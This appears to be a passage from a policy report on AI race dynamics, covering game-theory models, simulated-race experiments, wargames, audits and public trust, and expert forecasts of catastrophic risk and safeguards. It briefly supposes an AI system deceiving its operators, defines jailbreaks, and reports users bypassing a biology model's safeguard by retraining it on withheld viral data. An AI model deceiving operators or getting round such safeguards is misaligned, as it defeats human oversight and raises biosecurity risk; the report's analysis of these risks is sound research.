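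In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 3p on average and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should be careful if p is above 50%. Evidence that raised p from 40% to 60% would move A from rushing to being careful without any fine or inspector. The required level of trust also depends on a careful company's payoff when its rival rushes. If that payoff were −2 instead of 0, p would have to be above 75%.

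Repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game, because a company that rushes in one round can expect retaliation in later ones. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would weaken this effect by making the contest more like a single round.

It isn't obvious which game the AI companies are in. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Those stated preferences fit an assurance game. But an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same thing, since a company gains when its rivals slow down.

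A later model suggests that whether firms race or hold back depends on how dangerous the technology is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. There is no finish line and no single winner. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, as in the assurance game. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

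The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's development lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.6 whenever AI is ahead of safety, it lies between the boundaries and both outcomes are possible. If safety research sped up to g = 0.75, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Faster safety research helps here because a firm gives up less growth by keeping pace with it.

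A firm that slows down alone can still end up worse off. In one of the paper's intermediate-risk examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too, and this small loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

Openness about capabilities helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the opposite of the result in the two-team race. Firms can respond to what they see, so a firm that breaks an understanding not to race can expect its rival to start racing too. If firms can hide their most advanced internal models, one that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough.

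In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is also unsure whether its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, it is again an equilibrium for firms to stop immediately. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, even if a larger one would help.

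### When an inspection deters

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a certain penalty of 2 for rushing would reduce A's payoffs from rushing to 2 and −1. Being careful would then be better whatever B did. Real penalties aren't certain. For a company that cares only about expected profit, a penalty deters a violation when

q × P > G

where q is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the violation, P is the penalty and G is the gain.

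Suppose a company could launch a product two months early and earn an extra $200 million (an invented but plausible figure) by skipping a required safety test. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of at most $1 million for a single violation, so the company would come out $199 million ahead even if the regulator always caught it. Hiring more inspectors therefore can't deter a violation when the penalty is smaller than the gain. With a 25% chance of detection, the $1 million penalty deters only violations worth less than $250,000, and deterring the early launch would take a penalty of more than $800 million.

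A regulator that can also take away the gain, for example by blocking the launch, needs a much smaller fine. The condition becomes q × (P + G) > G. If the chance of detection is 50%, the fine must still exceed $200 million, but at 90%, about $22 million is enough. With a $1 million fine, the regulator would have to catch 99.5% of violations.

For catastrophic risk, it also matters whether a company is penalized for causing harm or for skipping precautions. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so Askell and colleagues note that it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. A penalty for skipping precautions partly avoids this problem, because the regulator can impose it before anyone is hurt.

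### Regulators and users

The inspection condition assumes that someone is willing to inspect. The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues have studied this with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy what has worked well for others instead of calculating the best choice.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which rushing multiplies a company's speed but risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. Suppose rushing makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close. If every company rushes, each gets its winnings 1.5 times as fast but keeps them only if it avoids a setback. Companies as a group therefore do better by being careful when the setback risk is above 33%.

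Imitation leads companies to be careful only when the risk is above 78%. Two companies that make the same choice share the prize, but a company that rushes takes all of it from a careful rival. If half of a company's rivals rush, rushing wins it three times as large a share on average as being careful. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, companies drift into rushing even though all of them would be better off careful, so regulation helps. Above 78% they are careful without regulation, and below 33% Han and colleagues find that enforcing caution lowers welfare.

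That last finding doesn't carry over to catastrophic risk, because welfare in the model is the average payoff of the companies in the race and excludes harm to anyone else. The model's results on timing are more useful. At a setback risk of 60%, rushing won out when the prize was close, and careful strategies won out when it was far away.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, added users and regulators. A developer gains by complying when the cost of safety is less than the penalty multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and the share of regulators who enforce the rules. If 80% of users adopt and half of regulators enforce, the penalty has to be more than 2.5 times the cost of safety. But in the basic model, enforcement costs regulators money and earns them nothing, so they stop enforcing, and no penalty is then large enough to make developers gain by complying.

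Paying regulators for each violator they catch helps somewhat, but under the model's formula the reward shrinks as compliance spreads because there are fewer violators to catch. The other remedy, for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record, works if enforcement isn't too expensive. The warning applies better to private auditors, whose income depends on the industry, than to a public agency with a fixed budget and a legal duty to act.

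Public trust is useful only if people can withdraw it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. Suppose a developer earns 4 per round from its users, safety costs 1 per round and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.5. Safe development then earns 3 per round. Unsafe development earns 3.5 per round if users never check, but averages only 0.35 per round over ten rounds if users check and leave after the first unsafe round.

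Users' checks deter developers from building unsafe AI, but once every system is safe, users save money by no longer checking, and unsafe development becomes profitable again. A penalty above 1 would remove the incentive to build unsafe systems. But a penalty alone isn't enough, because a developer that pays for safety loses money if users have given up on AI altogether. Bashir and colleagues found that safe and widely used AI emerges when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally.

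This may not apply well to catastrophes. Users can notice when a model gives them bad answers, but they can't easily tell whether it would help someone else make a pathogen. The victims might also never have used the model. Someone with more access than an ordinary user would have to check for these risks.

### Which conclusions survive

*A single winner.* Askell and colleagues point out that AI development could be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, and that companies that enter later sometimes do better than the first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between states in which the winner's advantage ranges from nothing to everything. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. A smaller prize weakens the pressure to race but doesn't remove it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the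 risk is low even though there is no single winner.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the related assumption that only the winner's technology can fail. If both sides contribute equally to overall safety, each side's precautions provide half as much protection but slow it down just as much. In the two-team case where nobody knows either team's capability, the risk rises from 0% to 50% under their formula.

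The hope that trust alone could be enough depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster would harm every company. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* hold back because a disaster would end their own profits. That is plausible for a loss of control that nobody survives, but less so for an attack that kills a million people with the help of one company's model, since the other companies might carry on much as before. A company that thinks the risk is negligible may also see a prisoner's dilemma where its more worried rival sees an assurance game, and reassuring it about the rival's intentions would then do no good. The inspection condition doesn't need shared harm, because the penalty gives companies a reason to hold back.

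*Safety measures that cause delay.* Some safety work is profitable even in a race, because customers want reliable products. But a race discourages measures that mainly cause delay, such as running long tests before release, withholding a profitable model or keeping a pledge to pause. These are the measures that matter most if a model turns out to be dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the decision to enter the race, and most of the other models also start with a fixed set of players. Expanding the two-team race to five teams raised the risk in every column of the table, although Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Trust also becomes harder to sustain as the number of companies grows. If one rushing company can spoil the result for everyone,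 a careful company might need to be at least 50% confident that all its rivals will be careful. With 90% confidence in each rival independently, its confidence in all of them is about 53% with six rivals and 48% with seven, so six is the most it can tolerate.

Penalties work however many companies are competing, but only on companies the regulator can reach. A newcomer in another country could ignore both the fine and the tacit agreement among the established firms. It would have less reason to ignore a safety method that barely slowed it down.

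## Experiments: simulated races and tests of public trust

Race models assume that companies respond to payoffs in particular ways. One way to test that assumption is to have people compete in a simulated race for money. Fernández Domingos and Han did this online between June 2024 and July 2025. They recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website for paid studies, paired them up and analysed the choices of 338 people.

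### A race for two pounds

Each player ran a company competing with one rival, and both chose a move at the same time each round. A safe move advanced the company 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each one, so players couldn't plan for a known last round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. An unsafe move also earned more points in the round itself, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

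Unsafe moves could cause the winner to suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had been unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. Players made unsafe moves about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

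In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. It is hard to know how much of that difference comes from the lower risk, because the groups played months apart and drew on different people. In the 10% group, 69% of participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

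After their predictions were refuted, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players tended to be unsafe after their rival had been. The coefficient was 0.607, so a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65% of the time after such a move.

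The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. The researchers had registered in advance a type of model that lets each pair have its own baseline level of unsafe play. In that model, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may just reflect pairs in which both players were unsafe throughout.

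The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. After both players made safe moves, each step behind raised a player's odds of making an unsafe move by about a third. That result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with leaders more likely to stay unsafe.

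### Penalties or less competition?

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should concentrate on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation, and not only on the risk that each developer faces. If players do copy their rivals' unsafe moves, this conclusion has some support, because preventing one company's unsafe move would also make its rivals less likely to follow. But every player had one rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment did not test how people would behave under less competitive pressure.

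The two risk levels had the same effect, contrary to the prediction, but this isn't strong evidence against penalties. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player who is also always safe ties and earns 59 points. Replacing one safe move with an unsafe one wins the whole prize and raises the total to 110.4 points, a gain of about 51. In the 60% group, that move brings a 6.7% chance of a setback, for an expected loss of about 7 points. In the 90% group, the expected loss is about 11 points. Both losses are far below the gain, so the result is not very surprising. A penalty large enough to cancel the gain might have worked, but no group faced one.

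The results on transparency are also ambiguous. After each round, players could see their rival's move, earnings and accumulated risk, which is far more than AI companies usually know about each other. They still chose the unsafe move more than half the time. No comparison group played without this information, so the experiment can't show whether having it made players safer by reassuring them or less safe by prompting them to retaliate.

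The experiment also left out most of what governance would add, since players couldn't talk or make agreements and there was no regulator. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public, and in some race models that shared harm is the main reason to hold back. The players were online volunteers spending about 20 minutes on a task with a bonus of at most £5, so their choices are a poor guide to how a company board would act with billions at stake. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, liability and commitments to later experiments, which would test governance measures much more directly.

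### Strategy games

Strategy games use better-informed players and let them try almost anything, but they lack experimental control. The best-documented game about AI is *Intelligence Rising*, which grew out of a game first described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a session takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI. Teams allocate research effort and choose whatever policies they like, in public or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

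*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most were for existing groups, including university courses, student societies, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. The players were therefore well informed, but many had never held the kind of job they were playing.

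Companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments usually reacted to problems after they appeared, and even their more forward-looking policies tended to fall behind the technology. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI.

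These patterns are plausible and resemble what the race models predict. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the game's designers built in the same ideas. They deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments act early, so a race in the game shows only that the governments didn't act early enough.

The facilitators also had a great deal of influence, ruling even on how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. The three whose recollections form the evidence had helped design the game, and they co-wrote the paper. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, which leaves much of the rest dependent on memory. Gruetzemacher et al. acknowledge most of these problems. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" of options based on research into how to govern frontier AI, but the review excludes the games that used it, so it can't show whether having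 those options would have slowed the race.

The *"Day After" AGI Games* are shorter, and RAND, a US research organisation, has run hundreds of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people at every intellectual task. In a typical two-hour session, players act as senior US national security officials and advise the president on a crisis.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four sessions with 50 players, including 17 current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and call for moves to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks.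 They didn't think the United States could do both.

In this scenario, a mistake about who was responsible could turn an AI accident into a war, which is a good argument for trust-building measures that would let one government quickly check another's denial. The players put more emphasis on better American tools for tracing attacks. Such tools would also help, but China would have little reason to believe their results unless it could check them.

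In another scenario, players' choices depended heavily on what they already believed. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six sessions in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Everyone had seen the same intelligence reports. More information about China's programme might not have led the two groups to agree, since they disagreed about how dangerous the technology was.

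A scenario can also steer players towards particular measures. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That may well be the right priority, but people who have just been told that a virus is spreading are bound to find surveillance attractive. They might have been more interested in safeguards in the model itself if the scenario had begun a year earlier, with a developer deciding whether to release the model.

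Girven, a member of the RAND team, says the aim of the exercises is preparedness, not prediction. They are useful for that because they can expose a missing plan or a decision that nobody has the authority to make. The share of groups that choose to race, such as four out of six, can't be used as the probability of a real race, because the designers chose the crisis and the players knew that nobody would be hurt.

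### Audits, labels and public trust

Other experiments test whether governance measures increase public trust in AI, and most find that they do. In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, respondents rewarded companies for auditing their AI and valued external audits more than self-audits. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, found that both measures increased trust, using vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical cases. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, concluded from 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people that labels can effectively communicate that an AI system is trustworthy. In later experiments, a simple certification label also made people more willing to use a system and less trusting of systems without one.

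That is good news only if the trust is deserved, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's safety. An experiment with hypothetical companies can't test this, because there is no real system whose safety the researchers could compare with people's answers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all AI systems are safe. A strict auditor gives its label to 90% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones, so a system with the label has a 90% chance of being safe. A lax auditor gives its label to 90% of the safe systems and 80% of the unsafe ones, so a system with that label has only a 53% chance of being safe, barely better than the 50% chance without a label. If the two labels look alike, they will raise trust equally in a survey, and the lax label will be counted as a success even though people who trust it are making a mistake.

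Scharowski et al. accept that a label is useful only if it is backed by a genuine and credible audit. Users can't easily judge whether it is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes interviews that Lassiter and Fleischmann held with professional AI auditors in the United States. Audit methods vary widely, and users know much less than the companies do, which can undermine trust in the whole system. One recommendation was to monitor the auditors.

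*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large preregistered experiment in the United States, found that people trusted AI search results more when they came with citations, even if the citations were wrong or invented. A long safety report full of test scores might have a similar effect on readers who never check them. This is a guess, since the participants were judging search results and not safety claims. But a test for dangerous capabilities is much harder to check than a citation.

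Honest disclosure can reduce trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that people turn against handing public tasks to AI once they realise how hard its decisions are to assess or contest, even if they also know the benefits. If the same is true of companies, a developer that publishes a worrying test result could lose trust to a rival that never ran the test. This is a reason to require the same tests and disclosures of every developer, so that those who are candid aren't at a disadvantage.

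For catastrophic risk, winning public trust is a doubtful goal in itself. People who trust a developer may put less pressure on it, and they might keep trusting its pledge to pause until the developer withdraws it. A more informative experiment would show people real audit reports on AI systems with known faults, then measure whether they trusted the faulty systems less. Regulators, insurers and rival developers would be even better participants, because they can act on their conclusions.

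## Expert forecasts of how much mitigation would help

Experiments can show how people react to a rule or a label, but not how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. To estimate that, researchers have asked experts how likely a catastrophe is with and without certain safeguards. The difference between the two answers is a forecast of how much the safeguards would reduce the risk.

### A twofold cut from "pragmatic mitigations"

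Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 completed every round. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030.

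They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. Catastrophic harm included more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

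The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks. The last column converts each pair of figures into a constant yearly risk.

| Risk | Business as usual, five years | Pragmatic mitigations, five years | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 4.7% → 2.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 4.6% → 2.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | about 17% | 9% | 3.7% → 1.9% |
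| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 3.6% → 1.4% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some disasters twice. For instance, an AI-designed bioweapon could belong in either of the first two rows.

The experts expected mitigation to roughly halve the yearly danger from most of these risks, whereas a strict risk tolerance could require a hundredfold cut.

The estimated risk from competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, fell the most, by about 60%. A likely reason is that the scenario assumes companies and governments make the effort to mitigate risks. This removes much of the problem, because competition is the usual explanation for why companies don't take precautions. The figures are therefore forecasts of what mitigation would do if it happened, and don't account for the chance that it won't.

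It is also unclear what mitigation the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they thought a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing system, in which case the average forecast doesn't estimate the effect of either. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which mitigations would work, so a legislator can't use the study to choose between them.

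The experts may have applied a similar discount to every risk. Average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale for all 24 risks, even though they ranged from toxic content to weapons of mass destruction. The probability of catastrophe fell further for the gravest risks, but Saeri and colleagues point out that these had more room to fall, and that their study design can't distinguish this effect from a belief that the gravest risks are easier to reduce.

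### What the threshold lets in

A catastrophe in this study need not kill anyone. The worst hurricanes cause $100 billion in damage, and ordinary crime could do as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Even if AI progresses slowly, the median expert in that survey expects reported losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031. Five years at such rates would total well over $100 billion. Only part of that would be due to AI, but an expert thinking of accumulated fraud could reasonably have given "catastrophe" a high probability, while one thinking of pandemics would not have.

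The institute's survey also provides a rough check on the level of the Delphi figures. It is part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as a carefully chosen group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the experts saw a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

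The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, with a threshold for deaths 20,000 times as high as LEAP's. It's hard to see how both forecasts can be right. Some of the difference comes from intangible harms, which only the Delphi study counted. Some may come from averaging, since Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the LEAP figures are medians. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the mean is 13.5% and the median is 5%.

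The answer format may also have inflated the estimates. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the last box out of caution. Every risk on the list received an estimate of at least 5%, even with mitigation, although one expert commented that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years.

Of the 826 invitations the researchers could track, 20% led to a completed survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form. People who volunteer for a long survey about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Each participant also rated only the risks they specialised in.

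These problems don't necessarily invalidate the comparison between the scenarios. If every expert overstated both probabilities tenfold, the true figures would be 2.15% and 1.2%, and mitigation would still remove 44% of the five-year risk. The estimate that mitigation would roughly halve the risk may therefore be more reliable than either probability. It would still be wrong if people who fear AI most also tend to expect too much, or too little, from policy.

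### Biological risk with named safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions about world events.

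The median expert's baseline forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The estimate with safeguards starts from a different assumption, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* makes clear. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. It then dropped to 0.4% if two safeguards were in place:

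- Frontier models have closed weights, so that nobody outside the developer can download and alter them, and developers protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- Major economies legally require companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders.

The experts estimated that the safeguards would cut the total risk threefold and the part that AI adds by almost 90%, from 0.95 percentage points above the baseline to 0.1. Summaries of the study often compare the 1.5% with the 0.4%, which makes the safeguards look slightly more effective than the experts judged them to be.

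These experts expected more from safeguards than the Delphi experts did, partly because they knew exactly what they were judging. They could also assume near-complete coverage, with the rules in force on every frontier model and in every major economy.

Loss of control also involves a different route to harm. Someone who wants to make a virus needs both knowledge and material, and the two safeguards cover different steps, so a person who jailbreaks a model still has to get the DNA past a supplier. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls these steps two critical choke points. An AI system that deceives its operators doesn't have to order anything from a supplier, and there is no obvious equivalent check on loss of control, so it would be a mistake to apply the threefold cut to AI risk as a whole.

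Both safeguards have gaps in practice. CSIS reports that users of Evo, a specialised AI model for designing biological sequences, have bypassed a security measure by retraining the model on the viral data its developers had left out. Screening that compares orders with a list of known threats will probably also miss some of the threats that future AI helps to design. Screening of synthetic DNA orders is not yet universal, and the Belfer Center recommends making it so, including for private-sector orders. The 0.4% forecast is for conditions that governments have not yet created.

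### Testing the forecasters

Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could match top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. By the experts' estimates, the yearly risk should by then have been rising towards 1.5%.

How much a test score matters depends on how much AI helps people do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this in a randomised trial in mid-2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

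Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them:

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

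The people who knew most about viruses did worst, though the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. So the experts expected high test scores too late and practical help too early, and a forecast of the danger has to get both right.

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helped. The percentages correspond to five successes in one group and four in the other, and a study of that size could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. Models have also improved since. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited biology training performed at or above expert level when they had AI assistance, but the tasks were ones they could do at a computer.

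After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would have raised it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial had found that AI increased the success rate from 5% to 25%. These revisions imply that AI had added less to the risk by mid-2025 than the earlier study suggested, so safeguards on AI models had less risk to remove at that point.

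### Which laws experts thought promising

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked experts to choose policies, whereas the Delphi study left them unspecified and the biology study fixed them in advance. Over three rounds, 24 US experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might lead developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues had already surveyed experts on specific measures in 2024.

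The RAND panel was not enthusiastic about any category of measure. It found incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. It found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their own study that voluntary action by developers would not be enough.

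The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because "promising" covers both how well a measure would work and how likely it is to be adopted. In a hypothetical case, mandatory audits would halve a risk but have a 10% chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would cut it by 10% and have a 90% chance of adoption. The expected reduction is 5% for the audits and 9% for the standards. A panel could rightly call the standards more promising even though the audits, once in force, would reduce the risk five times as much.

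Much of the panel's doubt was about political feasibility. Its members grew more sceptical about this from round to round and thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely in the next five to ten years. But politics doesn't explain all of their scepticism, because they were also unsure whether most categories of measures were desirable. They gave no probabilities of catastrophe, so it is impossible to calculate how large an effect they expected.

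Romanosky and colleagues published in March 2026 but collected the answers in January and February 2025, and judgements about feasibility go out of date fastest. In the invented example, the audits rank above the voluntary standards once their chance of becoming law passes 18%. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and members of Congress have since introduced bills to regulate frontier AI. The LEAP experts, whose survey closed two days before the June order, gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would block an initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The US government has therefore already imposed restrictions, though not through the comprehensive federal law that the RAND panel thought unlikely.

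### Pace as a lever

The same LEAP survey, from May and June 2026, suggests a different way to reduce risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by then.

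| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A fivefold difference by the end of the century is larger than the effect of safeguards in either of the other studies. Optimists and pessimists both explained it by saying that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. If they are right, slowing progress helps only to the extent that people use the extra time to adapt.

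The experts compared a world where AI progress is slow with one where it is faster, without saying what made it slow, so their forecasts don't show that a policy of slowing down would cut the risk fivefold. Progress might be slow because powerful AI is hard to build, and such a world could be safer for reasons no law can reproduce. If a law held back companies that could go faster, they would still have their know-how, and developers outside the law's reach would keep going. The survey didn't cover that case.

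Slower AI progress could also mean more deaths from infectious disease. In the next round of the survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

Expected deaths give a rough way to compare the two forecasts. In the forecasts, rapid progress adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity, or 800 million people, so the added risk amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths. If the gap in disease deaths opens steadily between 2030 and 2050, slow progress leads to about 11.5 million more disease deaths over the same period. Slower progress therefore results in fewer expected deaths,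 though this comparison leaves out every other benefit and harm. But if the true difference in catastrophe risk were 1 point rather than 4, the added risk would amount to 8 million expected deaths, and faster progress would result in fewer. The better choice thus depends on a difference of a few percentage points that nobody can check.

### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who favour ordinary regulation and resilience, want to keep this kind of reasoning out of government. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for human extinction by AI.

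Estimates of catastrophic AI risk rely on personal judgement, because forecasters have neither a record of comparable past events nor an established theory to extrapolate from. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Astronomers have never observed a large asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate the risk from physical models and thousands of small impacts. Judgements about AI differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

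A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But the flaw affects only about one forecast in a hundred and barely reduces measured accuracy each time, so by their calculation it would take around a hundred million forecasts to detect it.

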